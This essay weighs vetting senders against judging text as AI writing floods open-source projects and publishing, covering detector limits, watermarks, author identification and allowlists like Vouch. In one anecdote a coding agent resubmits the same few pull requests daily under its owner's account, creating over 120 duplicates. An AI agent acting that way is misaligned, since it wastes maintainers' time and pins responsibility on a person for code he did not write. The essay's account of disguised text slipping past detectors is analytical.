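# Vetting sources instead of judging text when AI writing cannot be detected

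## Judging a text and vetting its source

Vetting sources means deciding what to do with a text based on who sent it, either before reading the text or instead of reading it. Spam filters, publishers and scholarly archives have long worked partly this way. The idea has gained new support since language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it easy to produce synthetic text, which is text written wholly or mostly by a model. Readers cannot always tell synthetic text from a person's writing, and supporters of vetting propose that they choose among senders when they cannot.

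Open-source software shows the problem. Anyone can read a project's code and propose a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, reads the proposal and decides whether to merge it. The engineer Steve Francia, who created the widely used software libraries Cobra and Afero, described his backlog in *The Maintainer's Dilemma* (2026). Cobra had 118 open pull requests and 243 open issues (bug reports and requests), and Afero had 55 and 114. He had not properly reviewed a pull request on either in months, and he first noticed a security report on Afero, open since June 2025, while writing the essay.

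Machines did not create this backlog, since some of the waiting patches came from people who had studied the code and written tests, and a few had waited for years. But machines can lengthen a queue very fast. Francia set Jules, a coding agent, to work on two of his smaller projects and went on a cruise. He came home to more than 120 pull requests that contained only about five distinct changes, because the agent had resubmitted them daily. He had to confirm that each duplicate was one before closing it.

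### Three questions that run together

Someone who wants to judge that queue "by its content" may be asking whether a machine wrote it, whether it is good or true, or who answers for it. Jules's pull requests show that these questions can have very different answers. A machine wrote them, and they pointed to real problems, though none was ready to merge. Because Jules had opened them under Francia's own account, the project's history would have shown him as responsible for code he had not written.

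Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, and that every one involved AI to some extent. He can generally tell from the wording and length, but this doesn't help him decide which reports to dismiss, because they are typically accurate. Throwing them away would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws.

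Other maintainers mix judgments of the text with judgments of its source. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers in 76 projects had flagged as "AI slop", a term for low-value machine-made work, and sorted the maintainers' reasons. In 42 cases the code did not build, and in 122 the changes made no sense to the maintainer. In 82 the reason was the contributor's profile, and in 117 it was only that the request looked machine-made. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, the largest group. They merged fewer than 1% of the flagged requests, but that figure cannot measure the quality of machine-written code, since mostly the same people applied the label and closed the request.

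The Linux kernel project records authorship and responsibility on separate lines. According to its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and that human takes full responsibility for it. The "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and its version. Reviewers elsewhere seem to take a similar view. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience and found that machine authorship did not by itself lead them to reject a proposal. They wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing, a contributor who replies, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. For newcomers, they valued visible participation in the current review more than reputation on a profile. Rahman and colleagues also distinguish correctness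 from reviewability, because a correct change may still be hard to review if nobody explains or owns it. These are survey answers, and the 117 pull requests that simply looked machine-made suggest that practice does not always match them.

Judging content means using the text itself to decide who or what wrote it, or whether it is any good. Vetting sources means deciding about a text based on who sent it. Establishing who is responsible for a text is part of vetting its source, since the text can name someone who never agreed to be responsible or who does not exist.

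Source vetting differs from two similar practices, labelling a text's origin and fact-checking. Some AI vendors can label a text with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the wording that anyone with the right key can check for (Tewari, 2025, *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*). The watermark shows what made the text, but not who sent it or whether it is worth reading. On fact-checking, *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Establishing that a camera took the picture is authentication, while establishing that the fragment came from an Iranian missile is verification, for which reporters had to consult experts. A reader who vets sources does neither and relies on the sender to have done both.

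### Four instruments, and what an identity is

An allowlist names the senders a system admits, and the system refuses or holds back everyone else by default. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, offers a simple one. It announced in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that maintainers can limit pull requests to existing collaborators or switch them off.

Under admission by invitation, a newcomer (a sender with no record in the system) can enter only if a member vouches that the system should admit them. The preprint server arXiv calls this endorsement.

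Reputation is a record of past conduct that a reader uses to predict future conduct. It can be a formal score or one maintainer's memory of who took criticism well.

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a person. Each issuer checks that applicants are people and gives each person at most one credential. The credential reveals nothing else about the holder, including their name or whether they wrote the text they are sending.

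In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) combines such tests without any special tools. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database engine, and plans to give priority to pull requests from people who use the software, from earlier contributors, and from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He also favours proposals that another contributor has already approved, so he still relies partly on a judgment of the content, made by a reader he trusts. His plan sets the order of review but doesn't exclude anyone.

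All these instruments need a way to recognise a sender. An identity is whatever a system treats as one sender over time, such as an account, an email address or a cryptographic key. A pseudonym is an identity that does not disclose its holder's legal name, and the holder can build a reputation under it by continuing to use it. One person can hold several identities, pseudonymous or not. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur gave the name "Sybil attack" to the case in which one party poses as many by creating many identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central server and guard against a faulty machine by giving the same job to several. This safeguard can fail if one machine passes for a large share of the network, because the same machine may receive every copy of the job. He proved that without some kind of central authority the attack is always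 possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the parties' resources are and how well they coordinate.

This weakness also affects rules that seem unrelated to identity. In *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026, Stenberg reported that curl had cut the number of pull requests any contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes. The limit rations reading time, but it applies per account, so a person with five accounts can have ten pull requests open. It also doesn't catch someone who appears once and leaves. The flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts, and the typical account had opened just one. The data don't show whether each account belonged to a different person.

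### When a stranger is worth reading

A little arithmetic shows when it makes sense to sort by sender. Suppose that reading an item costs c, that a good item is worth v to the reader and a bad one nothing, and that a share q of the items from some group of senders is good. Reading one item from that group then brings in qv − c on average. Reading pays only when

q > c/v.

If c = 0.5 hours and a good contribution saves the maintainer v = 5 hours of work, the threshold is 0.5/5, or 10%. Suppose that 20% of the items from unknown senders were good before text became easy to generate and 5% are good afterwards, while the share among known senders stays at 60%.

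| Senders | Share good (q) | Average worth (qv) | Net gain per item read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 60% | 3 hours | +2.5 hours |
| Unknown, before cheap text | 20% | 1 hour | +0.5 hours |
| Unknown, after cheap text | 5% | 0.25 hours | −0.25 hours |

Twenty unknown items now take ten hours to read and yield one good one, worth five.

Among strangers, q can be expected to fall because writing no longer takes as much effort as it did. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plausible contribution once required knowledge of the project and sustained effort, which held the volume down. Francia quotes Bryan Cantrill of the computer company Oxide, who described the old presumption that, between reader and writer, "it is the writer that has undertaken the greater intellectual exertion." Known senders may still put in more effort than their readers,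 because they have reputations to lose.

Knowing the sender matters most when many items come from strangers. If a queue holds ten items from known senders, six of them good, and a hundred from strangers, five of them good, then 10% of the queue is good, which is the break-even rate for reading all of it. If strangers send any more items of the same quality, a maintainer who cannot tell the two groups apart does better to close the queue. A maintainer who can tell them apart can read only the ten known items and save a net 25 hours.

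The threshold also assumes that the maintainer has time for everything worth reading, and few maintainers do. In this example, an hour spent on known senders returns six hours, while an hour spent on strangers returned only two even before AI made text easy to produce. A maintainer whose known senders fill the week therefore never gets to the strangers, although reading them would be worthwhile. This is close to Lamb's complaint that new pull requests take up so much time that established contributors wait weeks for him.

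Checking a report often takes longer than half an hour. Christopher Robinson, the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at one time. He said a maintainer needs two to eight hours to deal with one. At curl, the share of valid reports to its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to Afroz and colleagues. At two to eight hours per report, a valid report had to be worth 12 to 48 hours of a maintainer's time to justify the checking when one in six was valid, and 40 to 160 hours when one in twenty was. The project ended the bounty.

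After curl reopened its reporting channel in March 2026, the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities climbed back to 15 or 16%, Stenberg wrote in April on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Nearly all of the reports were AI-assisted, and they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. So AI-generated text does not always lower q. Better tools raised it here, but the volume of reports became the problem. During one stretch in October, curl received about ten reports a day, which would take twenty hours to read even at two hours each. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library, describes a similar improvement in quality in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026). He estimates that some 80% of the pull requests he gets involve AI, and says the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year.

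For open-source projects at large, the best measurement so far shows a smaller fall than the worked example. Afroz and colleagues used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 merge rates in 294 popular repositories. The actual rate was 18.18% lower than forecast for people who contributed only once and 3.45% lower for repeat contributors. The first figure is a relative drop, equal to about nine percentage points, which implies a fall from around half to around four in ten, still far above a 10% threshold. Merge rate is an imperfect proxy for q, because it also falls when maintainers stop reading strangers' work, even if the work gets no worse. The forecast also had no comparison group, so the drop attributed to AI includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. And the data end in December 2025, before the flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' collection rose from 62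 in January 2026 to 342 in May.

### The argument for choosing senders

In a survey of 229 open-source practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they would be likely to adopt stricter automated tests, which judge content, and 39% said the same of verified personhood or endorsement by trusted members, which vet the source. Anyone arguing for a shift to vetting sources has to show that judging content will not be enough. That argument rests on four premises.

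1. The text alone no longer tells the reader enough. Neither a detector, a program that estimates from the text whether a machine wrote it, nor a quick skim picks out the good items for much less than the cost of reading them.
2. The source predicts quality. Knowing the sender splits the queue into groups that fall on opposite sides of c/v.
3. Identities are harder to fake than text. If they are not, whoever floods the unknown group moves into the known one, and its 60% does not last.
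4. The costs to those shut out are bearable. The break-even rule counts only the reader's hours, and a reader who refuses every stranger also refuses the one in twenty whose work was good.

The sections below test each premise. On the first, Tewari concludes that institutions cannot rely on detectors alone. That is a weaker claim than saying the text tells them too little, because automated tests and skilled readers also work from the text. The third premise holds only if the effort needed to create a convincing identity has fallen by less than the effort needed to write a convincing paragraph. Douceur opened his paper with a line from Judith Donath, who reported a claim that only time and energy limit how many online personas a person can have, and time and energy used to limit the supply of plausible texts as well. On the fourth, Lamb concedes that newcomers face a chicken-and-egg problem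 in building a record, and trusts that motivated ones will find a way.

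## What can still be learned from the text alone

The argument for vetting sources first assumes that readers can no longer learn enough from the text alone. The obvious objection is that detectors can, according to their makers, recognise synthetic text from its wording. In 2023 a theorem seemed to show that such detection would soon stop working.

### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that there is a limit to how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on how much human and AI-generated texts differ as groups.

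A typical detector gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which to treat a text as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more synthetic text but also flags more human writing. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance at all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

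Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, such as people and a model. For any set of possible texts, such as all those that contain a semicolon, people and the model each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

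Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out how the limit follows. By a standard result in statistics, Le Cam's lemma, a detector's false positive rate and the share of synthetic texts it misses always add up to at least 1 − TV. The share it catches therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate plus TV. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

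AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, but even that may be too low for a reader who must avoid false accusations. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of synthetic texts when TV is 0.1 and at most 51% when TV is 0.5.

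Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improved, and some of their estimates suggested it would. They added that training a model to imitate a particular group of writers would bring the two kinds of text closer still. But their theorem holds for any value of TV, and only measurement can show how large TV is for a given model and kind of writing.

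### Many texts from one sender

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the bound but disputed the conclusion that detection is hopeless. The bound with TV = 0.1 applies to judging a single text, and a reader who has many texts by the same writer can pool them.

Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's texts and 45% of people's, and the texts differ in no other way. TV is then 0.1, and a reader who judges a single text by that phrase is right 55% of the time. Given 100 texts from one writer, the reader can count how many contain the phrase, expecting about 55 if the writer is the model and about 45 if it is a person. The guess is then right about 84% of the time, rising to about 98% with 400 texts.

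In general, the number of texts a reader needs to tell human writing from AI writing grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two, so halving the distance quadruples the number. As long as the two kinds of writing differ at all, enough texts will separate them. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, where a reader can use the many posts to tell whether a person or a program runs it.

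This reply already depends on judging the source instead of the text. The reader has to know that the 400 texts share a writer, which requires a lasting identity, and the verdict is about the account. If a sender spreads the 400 texts over 400 accounts, the reader has only one text per account, much like the one-off accounts behind many flagged pull requests. The example also assumes that every text from an account has the same kind of writer, so neither verdict fits an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others.

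### Detection in late 2026

The distance has turned out to be large for ordinary synthetic text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web pages. People wrote 11,689 of the documents unaided, and models wrote 16,149. Nearly all the rest, 8,539, expressed a person's ideas in prose that a model wrote, rewrote or polished. Some detectors were programs trained for the purpose, such as the commercial product Pangram 4.1. Others were general-purpose language models, which each received one document and a fixed prompt, without web access, and estimated how much of the prose and how much of the thinking came from AI.

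Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, caught 97.3% of the fully synthetic documents. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents written by people, a false positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of the synthetic documents and flagged none of the human-written ones. By the inequality above, these rates are possible only if TV is at least 0.97 for the texts in this collection.

One error is too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and the 9,687 documents are a favourable sample because Desai and colleagues left out texts in other languages and some whose human authorship they doubted. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram labelled human. Some of those articles may be synthetic, since nobody could check who wrote them. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker. The models do not seem to have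 simply memorised the public datasets, since their accuracy on 200 stories newer than their training data was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

Detection is also cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that did about as well, costs 2.7 cents per document. A detector like this meets the condition of costing much less than reading, as long as the reader wants to know whether a machine wrote the text.

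Results are weaker when a model rewrites a person's ideas. The three strongest models that Desai and colleagues ran on the full collection recognised the machine's prose in 81% to 83% of such documents. Part of the shortfall arises because Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Many readers would call such a text human and would not mind that the detector missed it. The same three models spotted borrowed ideas 62% to 72% of the time in 50 stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

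An institution that allows some AI help and forbids the rest will usually face texts that mix human and AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram, flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots were in use. Karr and colleagues then had a model improve the prose of each abstract while keeping its content. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so a flag is a mistake only under a rule that permits such help. But a reader cannot tell from a single score whether a model polished an abstract or wrote it.

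The same detectors flagged 15% and 9% of the untouched abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI, so these figures cannot count as false positive rates. The rates also varied widely by field, with Pangram flagging 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. Scores rose with the share of long and academic words. We cannot tell from these data whether theologians use AI more than chemists or the detector responds to the way theologians write.

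### A queue of 10,000 items

Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 incoming items are synthetic, and that the reader's detector catches 97% of ordinary synthetic text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text. If no sender disguises anything, the detector flags 2,910 synthetic items and about one of the 7,000 human ones. But some senders do disguise their text, and the detectors that Karr and colleagues tested caught less than 4% of such text. Suppose also that a third of the synthetic items are disguised in this way and that the detector catches 4% of them.

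| | None disguised | A third disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items flagged | 2,910 | 1,980 |
| Synthetic items missed | 90 | 1,020 |
| Human items wrongly flagged | about 1 | about 1 |
| Synthetic share of the unflagged items | 1.3% | 12.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both cases, since nearly every flagged item is synthetic. The absence of a flag is much less reliable in the second case, where about one unflagged item in eight is synthetic. Of the 1,020 synthetic items the detector misses, 960 come from senders who set out to deceive, so a reader who relies on the detector alone mostly filters out items from senders who made no effort to hide their use of AI.

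The figure of one wrongly flagged person depends on using one of the best detectors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, flagged 2.15% of the human documents in Desai and colleagues' test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 people in this queue. If a model had polished 1,000 of the 7,000 human items, the rates in Karr and colleagues' experiment imply between 380 and 800 further flags.

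Even with a perfect detector, a reader would not know whether the items are worth reading. If reading an item takes half an hour and a good one is worth five hours, as assumed earlier, reading a group is worthwhile only if more than 10% of its items are good. A reader who throws away all 2,910 flagged items ends up about 730 hours ahead of one who reads them all if 5% are good, but about 730 hours behind if 15% are good, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases. At curl, where nearly every report is now AI-assisted and about 15% of reports prove valid, sorting by machine authorship would remove almost everything and identify none of the good reports.

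### Texts that give away their author

Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from its content alone. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The model received one review at a time, with no list of candidates, and named the right reviewer for 55%. Given recent comments from the discussion site Reddit, it named the correct username for 31%.

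The model identifies people more often when they have published more. It named the authors of 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in a forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there. It named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, and of 4% of stories by writers without a profile. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named none of the authors of 91 stories by writers unknown to it.

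A reader can check a signature by asking a model who wrote the text. If a message claims to come from a prolific author and the model confidently attributes it to someone else, the reader has reason to doubt it. Fable 5.2's stated confidence helps show when to trust its answer. It was 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. A match between style and signature is weaker evidence, because the knowledge that lets a model recognise a writer also helps it imitate one. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the manner of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum. The model had rated 166 of these accounts as familiar and also identified them from real comments. For 74 of those 166, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user.

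The method identifies people who already have a public record, so it gives a maintainer or editor almost no information about newcomers, where they most need help. Relying on it would also add to the bias towards known names. It weakens anonymous peer review and other systems that hide the author to judge the content, because a well-known researcher may be identifiable from the text even after an editor removes their name.

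### Watermarks and the European code

Detectors infer a text's origin from its style, but a model's maker can also mark the text deliberately with a watermark. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

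Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Of these, 82 had signed the part on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

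Text is the hardest medium to mark because, unlike an image file, plain text has nowhere to carry a signed note about its origin. The code therefore accepts a watermark in the wording as sufficient. Signatories must apply it to free-form text of more than 200 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The drafters acknowledged that a watermark may be less reliable in moderately long texts than in very long ones, so they let signatories restrict access to text-watermark detectors to verified experts. In June they judged that detectors that work without a watermark, as Pangram does, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. The rates that Desai and colleagues measured on undisguised text in December look better than that judgement suggests, but the law also requires robustness, and both detectors failed on the disguised texts in Karr and colleagues' experiment.

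Anthropic describes its watermarking method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes by choosing one word after another, and at many points several words would do equally well. Normally a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key combined with the preceding few words settles it. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit it. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

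Checking for the mark is a statistical test, as the research blog Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains. The detector uses the key to compute a set of ones and zeros for every token and takes their average. In human writing each of these values behaves like a fair coin, so the average lies near one half. In marked text it lies slightly higher. With m values for each of n tokens, the detector calculates

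z = (average − 1/2) / √(1/(4mn)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the passage exceeds what human writing would produce. Length matters a great deal. If the average stays the same, a passage four times as long has a z twice as large. Suppose a passage of 200 tokens gives z = 1.55. About 6% of human passages would score that high by chance, so the result is weak evidence. A passage of 800 tokens with the same average gives z = 3.1, which about one human passage in a thousand would reach.

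A positive result shows that Claude was probably involved in the text at some point. It doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and it carries no information about the user. If a person writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the full mark, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up their own drafts could end up with marked documents. Two days later Anthropic explained that a light edit leaves too few of Claude's own words for the mark to be detectable in most cases, so the risk is greater for translation and heavy rewriting.

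The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or heavily edited, or it may come from another company's model, which uses a different key or no watermark at all. Watermarks also work poorly on computer code, because replacing one term with another often breaks a program, which leaves the model few free choices. Open-source maintainers, whose queues are among the worst affected, would therefore learn less from watermarks than almost anyone.

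Most readers could not test text for a watermark themselves. According to Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection of its text watermark is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some business customers who need to check their own output. Anthropic's free public file checker reads the signed notes attached to images but not the watermark in text. A reader who wanted to rule out all the large providers would also need each one's detector. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

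Article 50 itself relies on the source in one case. An organisation that uses AI to write text informing people about an issue of general concern must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The code requires the publisher to identify who holds that responsibility. A responsible editor thus replaces the label, in the same spirit as the Linux project's "Signed-off-by" line.

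### Polish as a sign of effort

Readers judge texts by more than their claims. A cover letter that addresses the job in detail suggests that the applicant read the advertisement and wanted the post enough to spend an hour on the letter. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative only if poor candidates find it harder to produce than good ones do, and easily generated AI text removes most of that difference.

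In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this loss on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for employers' jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored proposals before language models came into general use, but not afterwards.

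Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of this market, in which employers can infer something about workers' ability from the proposals they put effort into. They used it to simulate the market with proposals that reveal nothing about ability. Compared with the market before language models, workers in the top fifth by ability got hired 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including the extreme one that written proposals have lost all their value as a signal. The fall in what employers would pay for a tailored proposal is the firmer result, because it comes from the platform's records.

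Scientific papers show a similar change. Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, analysed about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They trained a detector on abstracts to estimate when each author began to use a language model, and compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not. Adopters then posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN.

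The researchers also measured how complex the writing was and whether a journal or conference later published the paper. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. An editor who took sophisticated prose as a hint of sound work would now be misled by papers whose prose came from a model. However, the study is observational, publication is a rough measure of merit, and the detector would have missed authors whose use of AI left few traces in the abstract.

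Judging papers by their polish was also unfair, because it rewarded fluent English as well as effort. Kusumegi and colleagues found some of the largest gains in output among researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language. For them, a language model removes a handicap that had little to do with the quality of their research. Readers who stop relying on polish treat these authors more fairly, but they still need another way to assess the work.

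A quick skim of the text can now reveal only its obvious faults. Reviewers can quickly reject a change that does not make sense, or a report about a function that does not exist, whoever sent it. But this filter also weakens as models improve. De Icaza saw AI-written fixes get better, which is good for his project, but a roughly right fix takes much longer to assess than a plainly wrong one.

### Texts that a machine can check

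For some texts, a program can check whether the content is correct. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean or Coq, and a small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds as stated, whether the author was a professor, an amateur or a language model.

Readers need less trust in a proof's source when a computer can check the proof, as the four-colour theorem shows. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through nearly 2,000 cases, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept a proof that no person could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version in Coq, a program that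 checks proofs. It covered the whole argument, including the part done by computer. Anyone who doubted the original program could now check the proof by running Coq, without trusting Appel and Haken's code or Gonthier's skill.

The kernel confirms the statement the author wrote down, which may differ from the one the author claims to have proved. A careless or dishonest author could define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. A person must therefore check the definitions, assumptions and final statement, but can skip the proof, which is usually far longer.

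Automated checking can make items from strangers worth the reader's time. In the earlier example, five of the hundred unknown items are good, and each good one is worth five hours. Reading all hundred in full takes 50 hours and yields 25 hours' worth of work. If a program does most of the checking and the reader spends three minutes on each item, the total falls to five hours for the same yield. The break-even share of good items falls from 10% to 1%, so excluding a group of senders would save time overall only if fewer than 1% of their items were good. Knowing who sent an item would then save the reader at most three minutes.

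Software tests offer a weaker version of the same thing. They reject code that does not build, and they can confirm that a fix does what its author says in the cases someone thought to test. They cannot show that the maintainers want the change, that it is free of hidden harm, or that someone will look after it. They would not have helped Francia much with his 120 pull requests either, since a duplicate passes the same tests as the original. Most of what editors, employers and reviewers judge, from cover letters to eyewitness reports, has no formal statement for a program to check.

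## Allowlists

When no program can check a text and there is no time to read everything, a reader has to decide by sender. The simplest tool for that is an allowlist, which admits only the senders it names. A blocklist refuses the senders it names and lets in everyone else. The two differ in how they treat unknown senders, who are almost everyone in an open system.

Vouch, a program that open-source projects use to sort pull requests, can work as an allowlist or a blocklist. It labels every account vouched, denounced or unknown. Normally it admits only vouched accounts. If a maintainer turns off one option, it also admits unknown accounts, and the same file of names then works as a blocklist.

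### Why a blocklist fails against new accounts

A blocklist can only include accounts that have already misbehaved, and many of those never come back. The 1,786 flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. If all 76 affected projects had shared one blocklist from the start, and it had caught every account right after its first flagged request, it would have stopped 712 requests, or 40%. The other 1,074 were first offences. Blocking does help against accounts like the one that opened 52 of the flagged requests. Some projects already ban such people, so the data probably understate how many requests repeat offenders would otherwise have sent.

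The calculation also assumes that blocked senders give up. If opening an account takes a minute and reading a pull request takes half an hour, a sender who returns under a new name takes up thirty times as much of the reader's time as of their own. A blocklist is therefore less effective the easier it is to create a new identity, and on most websites that takes almost no effort.

Under an allowlist, a new account is useless to its holder until somebody admits it. This saves readers the time they would lose to bad strangers under a blocklist, but it also keeps good strangers from being read.

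### How Vouch works

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch in February 2026. He uses it for Ghostty, his terminal emulator (a program for typing commands to a computer). In the *Vouch* documentation, he explains, as Afroz and colleagues also do, that preparing a contribution no longer takes the effort that used to filter out many poor ones. Vouch is meant to replace that filter with explicit trust, by having people whom a project already trusts vouch for others.

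The list is a plain text file called VOUCHED.td, with one username per line. A minus sign before a name marks a denounced account, and a reason can follow the name. To change the list, a maintainer comments "vouch" or "denounce" on an issue or discussion, and the program edits the file. In a later version of the program (Hashimoto, 2026), anyone who can sort a project's issues can do this by default, even without permission to change the code. A project can also list who can vouch in a separate file.

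When someone opens a pull request, the program looks up the account. Bots and people with write access always pass. If the project has turned on automatic closing, the program can close requests from unknown or denounced accounts before anyone reads them. Projects can apply the same check to issues. Hashimoto wrote in his announcement, "I'm not the value police for the world," so each project sets its own standard for vouching.

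At Ghostty, a newcomer writes a short request describing the intended change and the reason for it. If a maintainer approves, they reply "!vouch", and the newcomer can then open pull requests without asking again. People who contributed before the system existed also had to apply. The project accepts code written with AI if the contributor can explain it without AI. Contributors who repeatedly send poor work go on a public list of denounced accounts, and bots close their later submissions.

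Mainsail, a web interface for 3D printers, uses Vouch with a gentler tone. Its guidelines say that when the program closes a pull request, it is not rejecting the contributor's work. Contributors can earn trust by writing good bug reports, helping others diagnose problems and joining the project's chat server. The guidelines also recommend starting with small pull requests, which is odd because Vouch would close those too, although a maintainer can still open and read a closed request.

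### What the gate saves

Even with vouching, maintainers still have to read requests from strangers. In the earlier example, a hundred strangers each sent an item that took half an hour to read, and the five good items were worth five hours each. Suppose a vouch request takes three minutes to read and all five good strangers are approved. The result then depends on how many of the other 95 are approved too.

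| Policy | Hours spent | Hours gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 100 items | 50 | 25 | −25 |
| Refuse all strangers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read requests, wrongly admit 10 | 12.5 | 25 | +12.5 |
| Read requests, wrongly admit 45 | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The gate is worthwhile as long as it wrongly admits fewer than 35 of the 95. Its benefit may also grow over time, because a good contributor needs vouching only once and may send ten more changes. But a bad contributor who gets in may also keep sending changes until a maintainer denounces the account.

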